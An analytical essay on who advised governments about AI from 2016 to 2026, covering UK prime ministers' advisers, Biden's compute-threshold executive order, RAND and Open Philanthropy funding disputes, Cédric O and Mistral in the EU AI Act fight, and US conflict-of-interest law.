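None of these bodies said much about the possibility that people might lose control of a very capable AI system. The Obama officials discussed it and set it aside. In testimony to Congress, Schmidt and his colleagues warned about cyberattacks, disinformation, biological threats, drone swarms and accidental escalation between armies, but did not mention loss of control. They wanted AI systems to be reliable, mainly because commanders would not adopt systems that failed unpredictably and Congress would not fund them.

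The European group came closest to addressing this problem, which was the subject of Metzinger's third red line, but it also retreated furthest. The published draft included a passage on long-term concerns, such as AI that improves itself without supervision, with a note that members found the passage highly controversial. A footnote in the final text listed general AI and superintelligence as examples of such concerns, and added that many people thought them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about catastrophic risks, had helped Metzinger with passages that were later cut. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

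In fairness to the early commissions, the AI systems of 2016 could label photographs and play board games, and OpenAI did not release GPT-3, the first language model to impress many outsiders with its range, until 2020. But the American commission reported nine months after GPT-3 came out and did not propose that an independent body test the most capable commercial models before release. Its proposals on testing dealt mostly with systems the government would use itself.

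The Obama report made the more useful proposal, which was for officials to keep an up-to-date list of signs that general AI was getting closer and report on it regularly to senior members of the administration. Felten's subcommittee had asked researchers what those signs would be. They suggested a robot that could do all ordinary housework, a single method that could replace several specialised ones, and a system that learned one task and carried the skill over to others, for example from translating Spanish to writing poetry in Russian. By the end of 2022 language models had largely met the last two descriptions. The council recognised that competition might weaken the plan by making companies more secretive. It recommended that industry keep the government informed, but left this voluntary.

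## Britain's prime ministers and their AI advisers, 2023–2026

On 29 March 2023 British ministers published a white paper proposing to leave AI to existing regulators. Seven months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted 28 countries and the European Union at a summit on the dangers of frontier models. In between, Sunak had met the heads of the leading AI companies and brought in two technology investors to advise him. Public opinion about AI had also changed, which makes it hard to tell how much the advice mattered.

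### From the white paper to Bletchley, March to November 2023

In the white paper, ministers set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked bodies such as the competition authority to apply them in their own fields. They decided that new legislation could wait. They mentioned existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, only in passing, as an example of an unlikely but very harmful event that a central team should monitor. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had encouraged this approach in a review of digital technology, completed two weeks earlier, by advising against regulating too early.

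On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), called AI "the defining technology of our time". They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to a Reuters report on Rappler, which also mentioned the March plan to divide oversight among regulators. EM360Tech reported that the three executives also agreed to work closely with a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Two days later Sunak discussed growth in the industry with Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company (UK government, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023).

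Ministers had announced the taskforce in March, before the meeting, and given it £100 million in April, mainly to help Britain build and adopt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In June Sunak made Ian Hogarth its chair. A technology investor, Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times in April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce hired researchers to test models for dangerous abilities.

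Sunak chose Matt Clifford and a diplomat, Jonathan Black, to prepare the summit. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people start technology firms and invests in them, and he chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to an Observer profile on Magzter, Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford ChatGPT a few months before its release. Hoffman had also backed Clifford's company. Clifford's business connections gave him both early knowledge of the technology and a stake in it.

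The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The governments there, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety.

| | March 2023 | November 2023 |
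|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | A passing example | The main subject of a summit |
| Taskforce's job | Help Britain build and adopt models | Test models for dangerous abilities |
| Testing before release | No specific commitment | Voluntary agreement with several companies |
| New AI law | Not yet | Not yet |

Sunak had influences other than his advisers. Two weeks before the white paper, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, but this was too late to affect the paper much. G7 leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima just before Sunak's May meeting. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023) shows that the warning shared the next day's front pages with a row over Boris Johnson's messages. The opposition Labour Party wanted to require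 a licence to develop advanced AI.

The extinction warning came too late to explain the wording used on 24 May, but it could have influenced Sunak's decision to hold a summit, which he announced on 7 June. The warning was not fully independent of the meeting, because all three executives who had met Sunak signed it. He might have heard the same worry from the executives and the newspapers and treated it as two independent pieces of evidence.

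The taskforce is the strongest evidence that the advisers mattered. It already had money, but public alarm alone would not have determined how to spend it. Hogarth's appointment probably did a lot to turn the taskforce into a testing team. There is much less sign that the advisers influenced regulation. In October 2023 Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and in February 2024 the government kept the white paper's approach. That approach suited companies that preferred voluntary testing, but ministers had chosen it before the May meeting.

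### Clifford's "two years"

On 5 June 2023 Clifford gave an interview to TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a news agency report, has the fullest quotations. Clifford distinguished near-term dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, from the possibility of AI more intelligent than humans. The phrase "two years" came up in both parts of the conversation, with a different meaning in each.

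Clifford said that near-term threats able to kill many people could come "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years' time". He was forecasting what the models could help someone do, not predicting that anyone would do it. He also conceded that two years was, from a developer's point of view, an optimistic estimate of when computers might surpass human intelligence.

Other outlets shortened this in different ways. McShane (2023), in *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'*, kept "could" but added "in as little as two years". The Week's *Ten Things You Need to Know Today* (2023) and the business site Verdict changed the meaning more.

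| What Clifford said | What readers saw |
|---|---|
| Expected models "could kill many humans – not all humans" | AI "will be powerful enough" to kill many humans, under the heading "AI human threat by 2025" (The Week) |
| Two years was when models might have these abilities | Society "may have just two years to save the world" (Verdict) |
| The chance that AI wipes out humanity is "not zero" | A "zero" percentage chance (Verdict) |

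The last error understated the risk, so alarmism does not explain all the errors. Most of the damage came from attaching the date from one claim to the outcome in another. Even The Week printed the full quotation in the sentence after its heading, but a reader who saw only the heading would have missed it.

The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that Clifford then said the headlines did not reflect his views. In a Twitter post quoted by Verdict, he wrote that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". This was a weak correction, because readers could not tell from it which claim to discard. The interview had also made the mistake easier, because "not zero" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in two, and anyone who wanted a number had to supply it.

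Two years later the narrower claim behind the headline looked reasonable, although the headline itself would have seemed false to readers who remembered it. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Nobody had yet used AI to kill large numbers of people in such an attack.

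### Starmer asks for opportunities, 2024–2025

After Labour won the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government asked Clifford for a plan to get more economic benefit from AI. His AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster, and annual reports from regulators on how they had helped AI to grow. It also supported continued funding for safety testing.

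Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*, counted 50 measures in Clifford's plan, all of which the government said it would take forward. Starmer also made Clifford an adviser to help carry out the plan. Even so, it probably influenced the details of policy, such as the growth zones, more than the direction. Ministers had chosen the question and an author whose views they knew, and growth was already Starmer's main theme. Many of the measures were also loose enough for a department to accept without committing much money.

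Clifford had helped one prime minister organise a summit about catastrophic risks from AI and another write a plan for adopting AI faster. It is consistent to believe that AI is both dangerous and useful, and Clifford had also talked about cures for disease in the 2023 interview. His emphasis changed when he was working for a prime minister who had asked for something different.

Labour had also promised to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Clifford's plan was at most a small part of the reason, since ministers were also trying to attract American investment and stay close to a new US administration that disliked such rules.

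Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) said he was leaving to spend more time with his family and called him "a pivotal figure" across two governments. According to Hersey's *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down* (2025), the post was unpaid and Clifford described the work as a year-long "tour of duty".

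### How Britain handled its advisers' investments

Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would test. When Sunak appointed him, the government said he had agreed to steps to manage the conflict of interest. These reportedly included selling his personal stakes in companies that built foundation models. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm.

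Clifford's potential conflicts of interest were harder to resolve. Entrepreneurs First had backed hundreds of young companies, and many of them could benefit slightly from a plan to spend public money on computing power and encourage the state to buy from start-ups. Critics in the creative industries objected in particular to the plan's recommendation to loosen copyright rules for training AI. The government replied that Clifford had declared his interests and followed the normal process. Ministers had also opened a consultation on copyright four weeks before they published the plan, but they had already received Clifford's work by then, so the timing does little to show whether he influenced the consultation.

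In the United States, an official can commit a crime by working on a specific matter that affects his own finances, unless an exemption or an ethics waiver covers it. Britain has no equivalent criminal law for its advisers, so they do not need waivers. Instead, the department and the adviser agree on what the adviser will declare, sell or stay out of, under codes of conduct that ministers and officials enforce.

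The British method can deal sensibly with someone like Clifford, who has small stakes in very many companies, but outsiders often can't see which meetings an adviser stayed out of or why officials thought a sale unnecessary. A US waiver may be too generous, but it must at least state the interest and the reason for setting it aside.

By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, Clifford's and Hogarth's investments make their 2023 warnings more credible, because the warnings seem to go against their financial interests. This is less certain, though, because an investor may also gain when a prime minister believes that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The case for discounting Clifford's optimism in 2025 is more straightforward, because it fits his financial interests.

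### From a test result to the prime minister

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. The institute evaluates AI models but has no legal power to demand access to them, so it depends on companies to grant it.

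Its staff publish many of their results. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that leading models completed about half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from 9% in late 2023. A minister's aide can look up such a figure and the tasks behind it, but could not do the same with anything the three executives told Sunak in private.

Later in 2025 Starmer gave the adviser's job to Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and stayed on as the institute's chief technology officer. Leung was close to the testers and could brief the prime minister in person, which removed at least two of the steps at which a caveat could be lost in the hospital example.

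The arrangement also gave one person a great deal of responsibility. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, crediting Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and building up the institute. Someone promoting Britain to AI investors has a reason to go easy on companies that might invest. Nothing public suggests that Leung did so, but with one person doing both jobs, nobody else was in a position to notice if she had.

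Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and became vice-chair of the institute and a security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office promised a successor as the prime minister's adviser "in due course".

### Who advised Andy Burnham at the end of 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. He abolished the science and technology department and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings, a first for an AI minister (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described technology policy as scattered across government, but Burnham gathered the main AI advisers near his own office.

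| Who | Post | Route to Burnham |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Vallance | Chair of the AI Taskforce | Reports to him directly |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister | Attends cabinet and leads the taskforce |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general of the taskforce | Through Narayan and the cabinet secretary |
| Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Directors of the AI Security Institute | Write to him; the institute is now part of his office |
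| Jade Leung | Vice-chair of the institute | Through the institute and the taskforce |
| Heads of AI companies | None | Telephone calls |

*AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out Vallance's terms, and *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports Ilott's appointment. The personal adviser's post was still open on 22 October, when *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a Guardian report that Burnham wanted someone to cover frontier AI, public services and the effect on graduate jobs. Burnham's main AI announcement of 30 November did not name an adviser.

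Vallance is a former chief scientific adviser, but the new job is different because the taskforce exists to carry out the government's AI strategy. The serving chief scientific adviser has no role in either the July or the November announcement, but still oversees the Government Office for Science, which looks ahead at new technologies and supports scientific advisers in the departments. Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist, took over the post from Vallance in April 2023. Before Bletchley, her office concluded in a paper on frontier AI that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts thought one very unlikely. This is close to Clifford's "not zero". Since then, the AI Security Institute has become the more important scientific source, and it can test the models itself.

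The institute's directors used that position in November 2026. De Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, and read out the directors' main conclusion with its caveat, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

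The Prime Minister's Office release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, left out the caveat "highly uncertain". It used "could" when describing the institute's briefing, but quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), out by the following morning, had "could" in its headline and no other sign of doubt. Unlike in 2023, anyone could check these shorter versions against the letter, because Burnham had asked the institute to publish it. He also sent the committee his own two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

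Some of Burnham's other evidence was harder to check. He told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the counts, this could mean a handful of attacks or thousands.

The letter can't have caused much of what Burnham announced on the 30th. He proposed a new cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement with four "guardrails", and officials would hardly have prepared these overnight. The latest Budget had already set aside £500 million for model testing and cyber defence. Burnham had telephoned Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, and he planned to speak to Altman. A cyberattack had also forced pensions ministry services offline the week before.

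The institute may well have influenced Burnham earlier, in unpublished briefings. His language had changed since July, when he launched the taskforce by talking about a new industrial revolution and said little about danger. In the November plan he asked companies to be open about their research and offered them independent testing, but did not announce a legal duty to accept it.

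## Advice in Washington, Paris and Brussels, 2023–2024

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on their largest AI models. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, and the French government was trying to keep binding rules for such models out of it. The order and the final Act both set duties based on how much computing a company uses to train a model. In Washington and Paris, critics alleged that people with ties to an AI company had skewed the advice given to the government.

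### How AI risk reached Biden

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, ran the work on AI. He was a longtime policy aide, not a technologist, but two colleagues knew the subject well. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, was an applied physicist who had worked in venture capital and led DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, had studied AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University.

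Biden also heard from people outside the White House. On 4 May 2023 he dropped in on a meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both attended, and less than three weeks later they saw Rishi Sunak in London. In June Biden met critics of the industry in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) also reports two cabinet discussions and two meetings of the president's science council. On 26 October Biden spent 70 minutes going over the final text of the order with aides, in a meeting planned for 30; Truman's last meeting on the hydrogen bomb took seven minutes.

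Biden seems to have been most impressed by things he could see or hear. Reed told the two reporters that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a voice into an invented conversation. Biden then made labelling AI-generated content a priority.

Reed also described a weekend at Camp David when he and Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. If Biden had not been worried before, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film cannot have started the policy, because it opened on 12 July 2023, weeks after the San Francisco meeting and nine days before seven companies promised Biden they would test their models before release. It may have made loss of control easier for Biden to picture, but the anecdote comes from an aide talking to reporters on the eve of a signing ceremony.

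### From a trend in training to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations

No one could give Biden a demonstration of the claim behind the order's reporting rule, that models become more dangerous as companies train them with more computing power.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, can do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a 10²⁶ run would cost about $104 million, compared with $10 million for 10²⁵.

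The scientific basis is a scaling law. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. The links from lower error to ability, and from ability to harm, are looser. Lower error usually goes with greater ability, but the curve cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear or when. How much harm an ability does depends on who can use the model and what protects the people it might be used against.

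In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They call it "an imperfect proxy for risk" and advise against using it alone to decide what a company must do. One reason is that developers improve models after the main training run, and they cite estimates that these improvements can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American threshold of 10²⁶.

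On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that the threshold for new security duties "could be" 10²⁶ operations, several times more than any existing system had used (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Alstott worked at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and had previously served in the White House. He gave no evidence that danger begins at that level, and he stated in the same testimony that existing models, which were well below it, could already help people carry out biological attacks. The threshold separated future models from existing ones, which is useful to a legislator who does not want to regulate products already on sale, but it did not measure risk.

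Under the order, a company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. The drafters treated this threshold as provisional and told the Commerce Secretary to define better technical conditions and keep them up to date. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, they set the threshold at 10²³. A second rule covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

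The order's text was fairly careful, and the caveats disappeared mostly afterwards. A news agency explainer from September 2024, carried by Tulane University under the headline *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, presented the threshold as a test of danger, although the order used it to decide whom to question. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. California legislators put the same 10²⁶ figure into a 2024 bill that imposed much heavier duties and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing partly that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. A milder California law of 2025 kept the figure. As with Eric Schmidt's $32 billion, later drafters adopted the number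 without the reasoning behind it.

This did little harm under the order, because crossing the threshold led only to paperwork. A regulator also needs something it can check before a model is trained, when nobody can test the model's abilities. Keeping the threshold current was a harder problem. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside researchers estimated, the largest runs would pass 10²⁶ within about 14 months. They also point out that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. It might need to fall because more efficient training lets a company build a dangerous model with less compute, or rise because falling prices bring in smaller firms with little capacity for paperwork.

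The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that officials can run such a reporting scheme, but notes that no one tested it against a company trying to cheat.

### RAND's part in the order

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz alleged that RAND had played an "outsized role" in drafting the order and that the result protected established AI companies. Matheny had served on Schmidt's commission and then worked in Biden's White House until mid-2022.

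Cruz's letter relied on Politico's reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rule. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny claimed at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the next week. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. Both statements can be true, since his staff could have done the work. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

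Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The order covers nearly the same subjects, but its drafters adopted weaker versions of most of the recommendations.

| Alstott's proposal | The order |
|---|---|
| Report large chip clusters, secure them and check who uses them | Reports on the largest clusters; Commerce to draft checks on foreign cloud customers |
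| Security duties for models above 10²⁶ operations | Companies report their security measures, with no set standard |
| Independent assessment, and the option to hold back unsafe models | Companies share their own test results; no power to stop a release |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour; an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure |
| Customer checks and screening for sellers of synthetic genes (two proposals) | Screening as a condition of federal research money |

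The argument that there was a conflict of interest rests on money and appointments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, in gifts of $5.5 million (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and $10.5 million (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and Matheny was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Another RAND scientist, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board.

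Cruz overstated some of this. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but it is a separate foundation whose main donor held shares in one of them. He described Matheny as a current trustee, but Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The trustees also hold no Anthropic stock. The larger gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it can't have paid for much of the drafting.

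A more basic problem with the theory that the order protected big companies is that its reporting duty starts at a $100 million training run, so it falls on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and spares their small competitors. Cruz could answer that reporting was a first step towards licensing, which would favour firms with large legal departments. Alstott's proposal for outside review did point towards licensing, but the White House left outside review out of the order.

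A narrower complaint, that the foundation funded people who already shared its view of AI risk, would be easier to defend. The donors had no need to tell RAND what to recommend. Like Sunak in 2023, officials may then have mistaken related warnings for independent ones, in this case from organisations with the same funder.

### Outside-funded staff in Congress and the agencies

Open Philanthropy also supported staff inside government. It gave almost $3 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, helps them find a place in a congressional office, agency or think tank, and pays them for a year or two. Most fellows received $105,000 a year in 2023. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department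 and the White House.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funders have a stake. The fellowship's backers belong largely to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members think advanced AI could be catastrophic and favour limits on chip sales to China. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks when he introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Nobody has shown that the fellow influenced the bill, and Banks's office did not answer when asked about it.

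Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to such criticism in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). He said that host offices set the fellows' work, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Zwetsloot also conceded that fellowships are not a long-term solution, because the government needs this expertise on its own staff.

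Cruz had opened a related inquiry in July 2024 with letters to four agencies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government, sometimes while paying their salaries. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* points out that agencies need not report these loans to the government's personnel office. This was his best argument, because outsiders cannot judge conflicts of interest among these employees without knowing how many there are.

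Buchanan had entered the White House this way. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records requests to show that Matheny had recruited him from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper linked his work on chip export controls to Anthropic's later support for them. But Schmidt's commission had recommended such controls in March 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old.

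### The advisory committee's answer on existential risk

Congress had given the president an official source of advice on these questions, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Its original members included Clark of Anthropic and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Twelve of the 25 worked for companies, and a thirteenth ran a software trade association. Most of the others came from universities, unions and civil society groups.

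The charter of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) covers "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. The Center for AI Policy reminded the committee's members of this on 18 October in its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023). In a short statement that month, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), NAIAC said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or draw attention away from AI's benefits.

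The members ranked the subject against other priorities, but they gave the president no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was and did not describe their disagreements about the risk. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a companion document, listed kinds of harm, from biased decisions to threats to global security. The Obama officials who set aside super-intelligent AI in 2016 had at least given a forecast that others could criticise.

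The company members don't fully explain this. Amodei, who ran Clark's company, had signed the warning about extinction in May, while many civil rights and labour advocates wanted to focus on present harms. A statement about priorities was probably as much as such a mixed group could agree on. It doesn't seem to have affected Biden, who within days signed an order aimed partly at catastrophic misuse. In November, the committee published a statement supporting the order.

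### Cédric O and Mistral

In France, public advice and private interest overlapped more directly. Cédric O had been treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a founding adviser to Mistral AI, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers set up in Paris in April 2023. That June he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In September Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed him to a new committee to advise the government on generative AI.

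The French magazine Capital reported in December 2023 that O had bought 17,610 Mistral shares through his consulting firm for €176.10, and that they were by then worth about €23 million. The shares were a little over 1% of the company. Early shares in a start-up usually cost very little, so the purchase price is not suspicious. The later valuation was based on one funding round, and he could not easily have sold at that price, but the shares still gave him a large financial interest in the outcome of a law on which he was campaigning.

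When O left office, France's ethics authority for public officials, the HATVP, had allowed him to open a consultancy on condition that for three years he did not lobby ministers who had served alongside him or officials who had worked under him. Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, accused him of a conflict of interest. O said he had kept to the authority's conditions and did not lobby the French government, and the authority announced no breach. He argued publicly that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models.

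Borne's appointment of O exposed a weakness in the conditions, which dealt with lobbying. A former minister who may not approach the government on a company's behalf can still advise the government if the prime minister invites him to. Ministers knew that O worked with Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the same committee, as did Yann LeCun of Meta.

### The fight over general-purpose models

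The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament added duties for the general-purpose models on which such applications can be built. On 10 November 2023, French, German and Italian officials rejected binding rules for these models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments circulated a joint paper about a week later.

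| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Documentation, risk reduction and testing for all such models | A code of conduct, with a published description of each model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with some exemptions for open models |
| Most powerful models | No separate category | No separate category | Above 10²⁵ operations: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
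| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. France lost on the main question, whether the law should bind developers at all, but it got lighter duties for most models, exemptions for open ones, and provisions for using codes of practice to show compliance. Macron complained three days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, but France joined the other governments in approving the text on 2 February 2024. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the EU's AI Office to risky models.

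The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and carries heavier duties. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the company may try to rebut the presumption. Clark expected the threshold to cover more companies than regulators had anticipated, and guessed that Mistral's Large model, released in February 2024, was above it. Mistral kept that model's weights, the numbers that make it work, private and launched it alongside a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the company described as Europe's open alternative.

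France might have taken the same position without O. His committee is unlikely to have influenced it, because it reported only in March 2024, after the deal. Any influence he had came through his public campaign or his old connections with Macron's circle, and outsiders cannot trace influence through those connections. Macron also had his own reasons, and in June 2023 he was already promising money for French AI champions and warning against regulating before investing. Mensch could make Mistral's case himself. Germany and Italy took the same position as France. Germany had a similar company in Aleph Alpha, but Italy had none of Mistral's standing.

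In May 2022, while O was still digital minister, France chaired the negotiations among EU governments and proposed a text extending the Act's requirements to general-purpose systems. The chair is supposed to look for compromise, so the text may not have reflected French preferences, but the French government became much more hostile to such rules over the next 18 months. The arrival of Mistral explains the change better than O's advice does. A French government with a promising AI company to protect would probably have opposed the rules whoever was advising it. O more likely helped persuade ministers that this particular company was worth defending.

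## The White House AI czar and conflict-of-interest law, 2025 to March 2026

France's ethics authority restricted Cédric O's lobbying but not his advice, whereas the United States regulates the advice itself if the adviser holds a government post. In December 2024 Trump picked David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as AI and crypto czar. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described the position as newly created. Sacks remained a partner at Craft, which had hundreds of technology investments, throughout his time in the post and after he left it in March 2026.

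### What the law forbids

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects his own finances. Under the text in the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, or any firm in which the official is a general partner. If a venture capitalist remains a general partner in his firm while in office, the ban therefore extends to matters that affect anything the firm owns. A wilful offence carries up to five years in prison. The president and vice president are exempt.

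Most disputes depend on what "particular matter" means. The ethics office's guidance, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), defines it as a decision focused on specific people or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer does not. A plan to reform all of health care is too broad, but a section of it that caps drug prices qualifies because it targets drug companies. In an opinion on whether the phrase covers rulemaking, the Justice Department concluded from the law's history that Congress had not meant "particular" to limit the number of parties affected.

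The conflict-of-interest law leaves out much of what an AI czar does. It applies to a junior official who drafts one paragraph on chip exports, but may not apply to a senior colleague who helps decide whether the country should regulate AI at all, even though that decision could move far more money.

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the holding, which means a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any size.

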